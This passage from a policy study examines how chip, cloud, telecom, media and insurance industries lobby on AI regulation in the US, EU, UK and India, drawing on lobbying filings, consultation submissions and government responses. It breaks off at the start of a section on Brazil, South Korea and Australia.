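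Verizon also listed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). For most of these bills, it specified an interest in "provisions related to Internet Service Providers". This suggests it was watching for duties or liability that might fall on network operators.

Verizon's third-quarter filing, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, lists the moratorium again, although the Senate had removed it from the budget bill on the first day of that quarter. Verizon's lobbyists may have discussed reviving it, or somebody may have copied the text from the previous report.

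The Competitive Carriers Association represents smaller mobile operators. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists more than 100 bills and resolutions, nearly all on subjects like spectrum, rural broadband, building permits and robocalls. Only one, the VET Artificial Intelligence Act, has artificial intelligence in its title. It would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, including checks by outside evaluators. The guidelines are related to frontier safety but would not require frontier developers to do anything, and the association filed the bill under privacy. By mid-2026 its filing had a general entry for "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence".

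USTelecom, which represents broadband companies, filed a similar *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025. The report's only obvious AI entry is a bill on edited and deepfaked media.

Insurers' federal lobbying has even less to do with catastrophic risk. Congress.wiki describes the property insurers' association as working on flood insurance, crop insurance, tax and road safety, among other things, and doesn't mention AI. A property and car insurance filing from July 2026 lists a "general interest in artificial intelligence use" alongside bills on stolen car parts and staged accidents, but this probably refers to how insurers themselves use AI.

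A cloud provider needs to reveal little about its lobbying. *Feeling the Elephant*, an essay on lobbying data by cainhillier, quotes a filing from late 2024 that lists a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to the lobbying firm West Front Strategies. One entry covers emerging technologies, artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, online platforms' legal immunity, privacy and government surveillance. Two others cover antitrust and patent bills. The filing doesn't show whether the lobbyists spent most of their time on AI or discussed it once, briefly.

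The music industry lobbies mainly on copyright. Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, told Bloomberg Government that the group has warned the White House and Congress against weakening intellectual property protections. Academic publishers are also expanding in Washington, where their international association hired a lobbying firm at the end of 2025.

The filings and reports from these industries list chip exports, broadband, deepfakes, patents and copyright, but no bill that would place safety duties on frontier developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to federal testing. Neither Nvidia's filing for early 2026 nor the Competitive Carriers Association's much longer one lists it. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed lobbying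 on AI safety standards, according to Axios.

This absence is decent evidence that the bill was not a priority for those two organisations in Washington. The evidence is weakened by catch-all entries such as "issues related to artificial intelligence", which could cover almost anything. Keyword searches also pick up unrelated filings. Cainhillier found that "safety" in technology companies' filings can mean protecting children from harmful content as well as controlling AI. Searches for federal preemption mostly turned up filings about financial institutions, because few people applied the idea to AI before mid-2025.

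### Brussels and New Delhi

The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It rests on an agreement among the three institutions that does not legally ban unregistered lobbying. An unregistered company may still send a letter to an official, but it can't normally meet a commissioner or get a long-term pass to the Parliament, so most serious lobbyists have a reason to register.

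Each year, companies and associations on the register declare their lobbying costs in bands, along with the number of people involved and the main EU proposals they follow. These spending figures are less frequent and less precise than those in American filings. The Commission separately publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so researchers can often find out who met whom and on what date, which American filings don't reveal.

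Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025. Rojas (2026), in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, reported that this was 55% more than in 2021, which implies about €97 million then. The total covers all of the industry's EU lobbying, and the share spent on the AI Act is unknown.

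Telecom, insurance and media associations file the same kind of entry, each declaring one spending band for its whole year of EU lobbying. An insurers' association's band covers capital rules and pensions as well as AI, and a telecom association's also covers spectrum and network investment. Differences between the bands would therefore mostly reflect the size of each association's Brussels office.

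India has no lobbying register and no law that requires lobbyists to disclose their clients or spending. In late 2012, Indian politicians learned from Walmart's filings in Washington that the company was lobbying American officials about access to the Indian market. The disclosure caused a political scandal in India, and the government set up an inquiry. In 2013, Kalikesh Narayan Singh Deo, a member of parliament, introduced a lobbying disclosure bill, but it never passed.

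India's nearest equivalent to a lobbying register is the yearly sustainability report that the securities regulator requires from the country's largest listed companies. Each company must list its main trade association memberships. The report also has a section for public policy positions the company has argued for, but filling it in is voluntary. Neither part requires spending figures, and privately held companies and trade associations don't have to file. The main public evidence for India is therefore what companies write in response to government consultations.

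### From lobbying to influence

Public Citizen claims much more than its data show about why Congress has not regulated AI. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The surge did coincide with the lack of legislation, but companies also hire lobbyists because legislators have started to take an interest in them. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to an American Action Forum count that POGO cites. The White House opposed most regulation in the same period and might have blocked it without help from lobbyists.

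The growing number of clients that mention AI doesn't establish crowding out either. It rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025, which fits Joseph Hoefer's complaint that AI has become a bucket for everything, but no filing records whether anyone dropped a frontier duty to make room for these clients' issues.

Lobbyists' own claims of success need the same check. Glazier told Bloomberg Government that there had been a "grand evolution" in the administration's position on music-industry issues between May and December 2025. The register can show whether the RIAA was lobbying the White House in those months, but not how much of any change was due to that lobbying rather than to court cases, other copyright owners or officials changing their minds.

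Under Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, a lobbying filing mostly helps to show that an industry could plausibly have caused a change in policy. Verizon's report, for example, shows that its lobbyists raised the AI moratorium with the House, the Senate and the Executive Office of the President in the quarter when the House passed it. Verizon therefore had an opportunity to influence the proposal, but a letter or a proposed amendment would still be needed to show what the company asked for.

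Registers can also show who pays the people who comment on AI policy. One of the filings in Public Citizen's study lists Hoefer's firm, Monument Advocacy, as a lobbyist for Netflix. The firm earns money from adding issues to the bucket, though Hoefer may well be right about Congress.

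## Submissions to consultations in the United States and Britain

Verizon's lobbying reports show that it raised the AI moratorium with Congress, but not which side it took. Consultation submissions, which are written answers to a government's public request for views on a planned rule, provide much of this missing information because the writer has to ask for something. But they are biased, because they contain only what an industry is willing to request in public.

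### What American agencies owe to commenters

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them, a procedure called notice and comment. The agency can reject every comment, provided that it answers the important ones well enough to defend the rule in court.

The political scientist Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, and they often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares this result with earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Both findings can be true, because an agency may ignore most business comments and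 still listen to businesses more than to anyone else.

### The sources that commenters cite

Tran and colleagues examined whether businesses give AI regulators more evidence than other commenters do, as the theory of information capture might suggest. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. Each docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information.

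These dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 for being shorter than two pages, then removed extra attachments and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which left 2,664.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types.

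Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters whose comments are the same length. The regression also accounts for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations. The figures in the last column below are based on a business comment of typical length, which cites about four sources.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
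|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Trade associations cite 3.33 times as many legal sources and 2.29 times as many government documents as individual firms do, but about the same number of research articles. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms writing from experience and associations making the legal case.

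They find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture, because businesses supply neither more technical information nor more formal literature than other commenters. They do see a risk from a few organisations of several types that repeatedly cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters account for 55% of all self-citations.

The study is better evidence about how businesses argue than about whether they overwhelm officials. Wagner's theory is about the volume of material that officials receive, and the study removes much of that volume by comparing comments at equal length and discarding the extra attachments. A company that sends 80 pages and four appendices could look no more burdensome than one that sends five pages. The results for types of evidence list 26 dockets for the same 2,664 comments, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to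 the other 14.

The main problem is that the categories don't separate the five industries. A chip maker, a phone company, a newspaper group and an insurer all count as businesses, and their associations all fall into the other group. The researchers gave organisations industry codes before merging the codes into broad types, so they could probably split the results by industry. Until someone does that, the only way to compare the industries is to read their submissions.

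### Five industries and one action plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and in February the White House's science office asked the public what should be in it. There was no draft rule to comment on. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) and promised only that comments "will be taken into consideration". IFP, a think tank, counted 10,068 replies and built a searchable database of them. The plan came out on 23 July.

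The comparison below uses a national trade association for each industry where possible, because an association has to take a position that most of its members can accept. The submissions were chosen by judgment, not at random, and exclude papers from the hybrid firms themselves, which have interests in both cloud services and model-making.

Cloud is the hardest industry to separate in this way. The Data Center Coalition represents both data centre owners and companies that lease a lot of space from them, so its requests may partly be those of frontier developers. For media, Just Security lists the News/Media Alliance, which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, among the respondents, but the table uses a form comment from animators that Tran and colleagues reproduce as an example of a duplicate. They don't name its docket, but its complaint about a "recent demand" from OpenAI and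 Google for copyright exceptions fits this consultation. No submission from an insurer turned up, though there may well be one among the 10,068 responses.

| Industry | Submission | Main requests | Mentions catastrophic risk? | The July plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Semiconductor Industry Association | Tax credits; narrower export controls; federal demand for American chips | No | Backed chip manufacturing; called for tighter export enforcement |
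| Cloud | Data Center Coalition | Faster construction; more power; more trained workers | Not in its summary | Backed faster permitting and worker training |
| Telecom | CTIA | More spectrum; preemption of state AI laws; voluntary rules | No | Linked funding to states' AI rules, without preempting them |
| Media | Animators' form comment | No special copyright exceptions for AI developers | No | Left copyright alone |
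| Insurance | None identified | | | |

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepts that export controls are "important and necessary tools" and asks for narrower ones. It wants the government to check whether past controls worked, coordinate new ones with other supplier countries and give companies longer to comply. Its stated commercial reason is that customers abroad provide roughly 75% of the industry's revenue, and China took 31% of US chip sales in 2023.

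The association also objects that chips have become the main target of efforts to restrict AI, and cites Anthropic's submission as an example of a company recommending this. It adds that people can use AI computing power without having the chips, in ways that chip companies can't control. It doesn't mention cloud providers, but renting chips through the cloud fits the description, so the association is in effect directing regulators towards the chip makers' own biggest customers. The earlier prediction was that cloud providers would break with their suppliers over exports, but here the friction comes from the suppliers.

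Another request is that government buyers of AI systems use several vendors. As the leading seller, Nvidia has the least to gain from this, so the paper probably isn't just Nvidia's view under another name. Its concerns closest to AI safety are model poisoning (deliberate tampering with a model or its training data) and vendors training models on chip companies' secrets.

CTIA (2025), the wireless industry's association, begins its submission with spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. It argues that AI will increase mobile traffic, so the first step towards AI leadership is to find more frequencies for 5G. AI gives operators a new reason to ask for spectrum, which they wanted long before chatbots.

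CTIA's second theme, preemption of state AI laws, matters far more for frontier AI. Two of its five headline recommendations call for preemption, and neither makes an exception for safety. No state had yet passed a frontier safety law in March 2025. A federal law on CTIA's terms could have stopped California, New York and Illinois from passing theirs, and so prevented most American frontier AI duties. The submission doesn't discuss the catastrophic risks those laws address.

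Verizon (2025) filed separately and went further, asking the federal government to preempt even general laws that predate AI if they "unduly" inhibit its use. As an example of what states might do, Verizon cited a California bill that would have exposed developers to criminal liability. This was probably SB 1047, the frontier safety bill that Newsom vetoed; an early draft required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. If so, Verizon, a telecom operator with no frontier model, was using a frontier safety bill to argue against state regulation in general.

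The predictions about telecom are only moderately accurate. CTIA wants a company that builds on someone else's model to count as a developer only if it changes the model in a "transformative and extensive way", an exemption that fits its self-interest. But CTIA doesn't ask developers to give their customers more information or to accept liability, and says that responsibility for risk should be shared. In this consultation, it prioritized less regulation for everyone over better terms from its suppliers.

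CTIA's footnotes also show the persistence that Wagner describes. One lists five comments that CTIA sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, between September 2021 and January 2023, while NIST was writing its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The comments don't prove that CTIA changed the framework, but CTIA now recommends it as the model for any further policy. USTelecom, the association of broadband companies, similarly asks for fewer barriers to AI and for market-driven standards in its *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025).

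For the cloud industry, the Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Press Release* describes more than 30 recommendations for removing obstacles to building and running data centres, including limited access to power and a shortage of workers. These would make frontier training cheaper and faster, but none would change the duties that apply to frontier AI.

Insurance agents, who sell policies on insurers' behalf, did take a position on preemption a few months later. On 16 June 2025 the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents wrote to Senate leaders opposing the AI moratorium. Its *Let States Regulate Artificial Intelligence* explains that states have regulated insurance for over a century and that a 1945 law protects this arrangement. The agents were defending their own regulators. Had the letter worked, it would also have helped to protect future frontier AI laws, which the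 agents had no particular reason to care about. If an amendment had exempted insurance from the moratorium, their response would have shown how far they supported state regulation beyond their own industry.

### Requests that came back in the plan

The Data Center Coalition thanked President Trump on the day the AI Action Plan appeared and announced that "many of our policy recommendations were incorporated". Its *AI Action Plan Statement* singles out permitting and workforce training. The plan does overlap with the coalition's recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) describes proposed changes to environmental review, and IAPP's *AI in every home* notes that the White House issued an executive order on data-centre permitting alongside the plan. Unlike the plan, the order binds federal agencies.

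However, the coalition was asking for what the administration already wanted. The request for information followed an executive order on removing barriers to AI leadership, and CTIA's submission quotes Vice President Vance's statement in Paris a month earlier that the AI future "will be won by building". Where the plan matches the coalition's requests, the administration may have influenced the coalition rather than the other way round. With 10,068 submissions, almost anything in the plan would also match a request in one of them.

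Export controls are a more useful test of influence because the chip industry wanted something that the White House had not already promised. The industry mostly lost in the AI Action Plan. According to Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*, the plan directed the Commerce Department to explore location checks on advanced chips and to expand monitoring in countries where smuggling is likely. But by December, within five months of the plan, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s in China, so judging the industry's influence from the plan alone would have been misleading.

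Comparing the submissions with the plan can also miss requests that were granted elsewhere. The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July, before the plan came out, restored the government's power to auction spectrum, which was CTIA's first request, and the immediate tax deduction for domestic research, which was one of the chip association's requests.

The plan gave the telecom industry part of what it wanted on preemption. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policy documents, says the plan would revise federal funding according to a state's "AI climate". In September the telecom regulator opened an inquiry, which PYMNTS traces to the plan, into whether it could override state limits on AI. Telecom associations backed the idea. Crediting CTIA with starting this would call for a draft of the plan from before March without the idea, or a record of officials taking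 it from CTIA's submission.

The contents list of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also includes sections on evaluating national security risks in frontier models and on biosecurity, though none of the submissions in the table asked for either. These headings concern work for the government and place no duties on developers of frontier models. Requests about power lines and spectrum evidently did not keep these subjects out of the plan. That is only weak evidence that such requests don't crowd them out in Congress, because a plan can cover any number of subjects and Congress can take up far fewer.

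### Britain's copyright consultation

Media companies and creative workers had far more visible success in Britain. The government's consultation on copyright and AI ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and offered four options:

- option 0: leave the law as it was;
- option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases;
- option 2: let developers train on copyrighted works without permission;
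- option 3: let developers train on them unless the owner opts out, with some transparency about what they use.

The government said at the start that it preferred option 3. Well-known figures in the creative industries campaigned against any use of their work without explicit consent (Squire Patton Boggs, *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI companies were also unenthusiastic about the government's choice. OpenAI favoured the broader exception in option 2, and Google argued that training on the open web should be free.

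Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, puts the number of responses at 11,520. The most quoted result is that 88% wanted licences in all cases, against 3% for option 3. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) explain in a footnote to *Dream Machine*, a book on AI and creative work, that these percentages cover only the 10,112 responses submitted through the online portal, out of a slightly different total of 11,514. They exclude about 1,400 emailed responses.

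The missing emails can't have changed the outcome, because the 88% comes to about 8,900 responses, which would still be 77% of the total if every email had opposed licensing. Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who feared for their income had a strong reason to reply, and campaigners encouraged them to, so the figure measures mobilisation rather than the opinion of the British public or of British creators. The blurb of Woodbridge and O'Hare's own book nevertheless presents it as "88% of UK creators".

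Tran and colleagues excluded mass-campaign comments partly because earlier research had found that they had little measurable effect on American rules. In Britain, the government completely changed its position after a mass response, but ministers were deciding what to put before Parliament and had to consider votes there as well as the quality of the arguments. The House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose what they train on. Ministers resisted, but accepted a duty to report on the subject within nine months of the Data (Use and Access) Act becoming law in June.

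The government published that report on 18 March 2026, just inside the deadline. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the government would not proceed with any of the four options for the time being, while Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says all four remain possible. These accounts are compatible because the government no longer preferred any option but had not ruled any out. The government promised more work on transparency and licensing, and a consultation on digital replicas of real people in summer 2026. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the options' costs and benefits because the evidence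 was changing too quickly.

The media industry stopped the option it strongly opposed but did not get the one that 88% of portal responses supported. This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the American plan, because the government stated a preference, the industry campaigned against it, and the minister mentioned the industry's opposition when dropping it. The AI companies' lukewarm replies probably helped, since option 3 had few supporters on either side.

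The two sides disagree about which copyright rule would serve the public, and whether this was regulatory capture depends on the answer. None of the four options concerned dangerous capabilities, so the campaign did not change the duties of frontier AI developers. It could have weakened those duties only by taking policymakers' attention away from them.

### The missing frontier bill

The British government was planning a law on frontier AI when the consultation opened. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative programme, repeated the idea in vaguer terms without naming a bill. Ministers later said they wanted to make the developers' voluntary agreements on safety testing legally binding, but they had not introduced a bill by the end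 of 2025.

On 24 February 2025, a day before the copyright consultation closed, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned a single "comprehensive" bill to cover both AI safety and copyright.

The June report links the two subjects directly. A safety bill that could have gone ahead alone would now have to wait for an agreement on copyright, which the March 2026 report shows was still far away. Copyright is therefore a plausible cause of the second delay. It is a poor explanation for the first delay, in February, which can't have resulted from the 88% because nobody had counted the responses yet.

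Ministers also decided to combine copyright and AI safety. The creative industries had asked for copyright protection, which did not require delaying a safety bill. The March 2026 report doesn't settle whether copyright delayed the bill, since its legal purpose was to consider the use of copyright works in AI development. Better evidence would be a record showing that a draft safety bill was ready in early 2025 and that officials shelved it until they had resolved copyright. Without that, it is just as likely that the US government's hostility to AI regulation had already stopped the bill, and that copyright gave ministers a convenient reason not to revive it.

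## Consultations in India and three other countries

Unlike Britain's government, India's never promised a law on frontier AI, so the main question about its consultations is whether any industry asked for one.

Four public bodies do most of the work on AI rules in India. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) sets general AI policy. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) consults the public and advises the government, which can ignore its advice. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (the industry department) handles copyright. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the telecom ministry, writes technical standards.

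| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on AI | TRAI | 20 July 2023 | Advice to the government |
| Standard for rating the fairness of AI systems | Telecommunication Engineering Centre | July 2023 | Voluntary |
| AI governance guidelines | IT ministry | 5 November 2025 | Not binding |
| Working paper on AI and copyright, part 1 | Industry department | 8 December 2025 | Proposal only |
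| Draft guidelines on AI in telecom | TRAI | 30 October 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 27 November |

Some reports date the IT ministry's guidelines to February 2026, when the government presented them again at an international AI summit in Delhi.

The engineering centre's standard sets out how to test AI systems for bias and rate them. The centre has since worked on robustness and on a common format for recording AI incidents. This work addresses ordinary reliability problems for a phone network, and none of it tests for dangerous capabilities.

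### The telecom operators and their regulator

In August 2022 India's telecom regulator, TRAI, asked the public dozens of questions about AI and large datasets. The Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI, 2022) wanted the regulator to leave AI "to the market players for now". It argued that AI was too new to pose any risk of market failure, that biased data would not be a problem in telecom, and that the risks came from using data in general, not from AI.

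Reliance Jio (2022), India's largest mobile operator, took bias and privacy more seriously. It endorsed audits, human oversight of high-risk systems and fallback plans for when AI fails, but only as principles. It wanted an expert body without statutory powers to write them, and it opposed a dedicated AI regulator.

Jio and COAI both call legislation premature, in identical sentences. Their papers also share most of a passage urging TRAI to wait for a data protection law before recommending anything. Jio sent its paper three days before COAI did. COAI may have reused text from Jio, one of its members, or both may have worked from one draft, but either way the papers shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

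Among the operators, Jio expected AI to improve networks and customer service, while Airtel and Vodafone Idea thought it was too early to tell how useful AI would be, according to w.media's *India's Telecos Split Over AI & Big Data Benefits*. Nasscom, the software industry's association, replied jointly with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body that Nasscom set up. According to DSCI's own summary, they mainly argued that regulators shouldn't look for one universal definition of AI.

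When TRAI asked about AI's risks, COAI and Jio named privacy, bias and security, and COAI added tampering with training data. Neither mentioned mass casualties or loss of human control. But both answered in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think now.

TRAI rejected the operators' main requests. In July 2023 it proposed that the government "immediately" create an independent statutory authority to regulate AI, as Udayavani's *TRAI recommends framework to regulate AI development* (2023) reported. It included an advisory body like the one Jio had described, but placed it under the new authority. TRAI also didn't wait for the data protection law, which Parliament passed three weeks later.

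The operators had argued that the telecom regulator should hold back because AI was a general technology and not a telecom service. TRAI (2023) agreed that AI affected every sector, and therefore proposed a framework for all of them.

The government didn't follow TRAI's advice. An undated trade press report, *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*, describes the proposals as still under consideration, and the IT ministry's guidelines of November 2025 leave AI to existing regulators. The operators therefore got the outcome they wanted, at least for a while, even though they had failed to persuade TRAI.

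TRAI has now proposed rules for the operators themselves. Its October 2026 draft would require each company to have a board-approved AI policy, classify its systems by risk and name an officer to approve each one before use. EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) adds that companies would have to record every AI incident and report the serious ones to TRAI. They would be accountable even for AI they bought from others, which Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) also emphasised.

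This is close to the opposite of what COAI wanted in 2022. It also conflicts with the earlier prediction that telecom operators want developers to bear responsibility when models fail. The draft places no duty on a frontier developer that only supplies a model. It could still affect developers indirectly, because an operator that is responsible for a supplier's model has a reason to demand incident reports and test results in its contract.

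The draft comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk where it raises concerns about deliberate attacks on critical parts of the network. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, raised similar problems at a COAI event in September, including whether staff could quickly override a wrong automated decision and whether services would continue if an AI function failed (The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026)). A failure of a national phone network could kill people, but TRAI's remedy concerns how operators run the network, not what frontier models can do.

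### A compulsory licence for training data

Indian media companies have challenged AI training on their work in court as well as in consultations. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles. Members of the Digital News Publishers Association and several large music labels then asked to join the case. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, and the Producers Guild of India urged the government to reject an exception that would let developers copy works for training without permission.

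Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group has interests on several sides of this dispute. It owns Jio, is building data centres for AI, and controls Network18, one of the publishers that sought to join ANI's case. A paper from Jio is therefore a poor guide to what the group as a whole wants.

The industry department set up a committee on the subject in April 2025. According to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted. It proposed a compulsory licence, which would work as follows:

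1. A developer gets lawful access to a work, for example by subscribing to a news site. The licence would not entitle it to get around a paywall.
2. The developer trains on the work without asking the owner, who can't refuse.
3. It pays nothing until it launches a commercial product. It then owes royalties, which the committee suggested basing on revenue.
4. A body appointed by the government sets the rate, and the courts can review it.
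5. One central organisation, made up of groups that represent copyright owners, collects the money.
6. Those groups distribute it to creators, including creators who aren't their members.

Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* (2025) describes the requirement of lawful access, and Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model* describes the payment arrangements. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a developer with $2 billion in relevant revenue would owe $20 million a year, regardless of how many Indian works it had used. A university that trained a model and never sold it would owe nothing.

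The IT ministry supported the DPIIT plan, and Sharma (2025) reported in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* that most of the committee did too. Nasscom formally dissented. According to The Hindu, it had one seat on the committee and represents companies including Google, Meta and Amazon. Nasscom called compulsory royalties a tax on innovation and wanted developers to be free to copy openly available material unless publishers opted out.

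So the association that represents the AI developers was defending publishers' right to opt out, which the committee proposed to abolish. The committee replied that small creators could not enforce an opt-out. *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, from the digital rights group SFLC.in, objects on behalf of creators who would rather keep their work out of AI altogether, and of programmers who share code under open licences with conditions attached.

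In mid-2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to block ChatGPT while ANI's case continued. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. The judge reasoned partly that developing models would become unviable if developers needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. He also disagreed with the industry department's paper. But the point about multiple licences is a stronger objection to voluntary licensing than to the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one.

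Publishers haven't conceded. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers against reading too much into an interim order. The newspaper's publisher is among the publishers that sought to join ANI's case, so it has a stake in the outcome.

The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026. It had still not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Neither the developers nor the media companies have yet obtained a change in the law.

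### Catastrophic risk in the guidelines

The IT ministry's committee opened the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) by noting that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in fields such as scientific research within a decade. It then concluded that India doesn't need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Its overview of those risks covers malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security.

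PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, also mentions loss of control over AI systems. But "systemic risks" here means market concentration and geopolitical instability, which is quite different from the phrase's meaning in the EU AI Act.

The committee recommended mandatory human oversight of AI in sensitive and critical sectors to address loss of control. That duty would fall on the banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI rather than on the model's developer. The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, transparency reports and an AI Safety Institute with enough resources to do research and draft standards. None of these recommendations would create a duty specific to frontier AI, and PIB acknowledges in its summary that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

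Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025)). The guidelines have no legal force, so this is true only where another law restricts deployment.

A deeper problem is that the committee prefers rules based on "empirical evidence of harm", but the first clear evidence of some risks might be a catastrophe. Its approach works reasonably well for deepfakes, which have identifiable victims, and the government has issued binding rules with short deadlines for removing them. The committee left room for new laws as AI's capabilities grow, but put them in the long-term part of its plan.

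None of the industry respondents described above asked for a duty specific to frontier AI. Jio came closest when it supported audits and fallback plans as principles for high-risk applications.

### Development policy or lobbying?

India's AI guidelines resemble the 2022 submission from Jio, the country's largest telecom operator. Jio wanted no new AI regulator, a review of existing laws, light rules that vary with the risk, and an expert advisory body to watch for new developments, and the guidelines contain a version of each. This similarity alone does not show that Jio shaped the guidelines.

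Jio was more likely repeating ideas the government already held. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national strategy in 2018 that presented AI mainly as a tool for growth and inclusion. Jio and COAI both cite NITI Aayog's later work on responsible AI. The guidelines' seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", come from a committee of India's central bank. The early draft that a government subcommittee released for comment in January 2025 already proposed a coordinating body, an incident database and voluntary commitments, so those features can't have come from the comments.

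The government is also a large investor in AI. It has put more than 38,000 processors into a subsidised national computing service and wants to reach 100,000, according to PIB. The committee called growth, inclusion and competitiveness the "primary goal at this stage". A government with that goal and few frontier developers of its own has little reason to impose duties on frontier AI, even without lobbying.

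The copyright proposal also fits this explanation. The guidelines suggest changing the law to allow large-scale training while protecting copyright owners. A compulsory licence would guarantee developers access to the data and send money, much of it from foreign companies, to Indian creators. Neither side had asked for this arrangement, so it is hard to describe as capture by either.

The influence of cloud companies and data-centre investors is harder to establish. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced Indian investments worth about $67 billion by December 2025, though Amazon's $35 billion covers all its businesses in the country. In its February 2026 budget the government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Investors had worried that running servers in India would expose their worldwide cloud revenue to Indian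 tax. The government wanted the data centres anyway, so the tax holiday would have suited both sides. Without a record of the negotiations, it isn't possible to say who first suggested it. The tax holiday made training and running models cheaper without changing anybody's safety duties.

One episode does point to industry influence. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. The change came so quickly that the objections plausibly caused it, but the loudest complaints came from people who build AI products rather than from telecom operators, publishers or insurers.

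Development policy explains the direction of Indian AI policy better than lobbying does, though lobbying probably shaped some of the details. If TRAI drops the clause on suppliers' AI from its latest draft, and the operators turn out to have objected to it, that would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between Jio's paper and the guidelines.

### Brazil, South Korea and Australia

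All three countries have considered some kind of duty for powerful models, so an industry there could have strengthened or weakened one.

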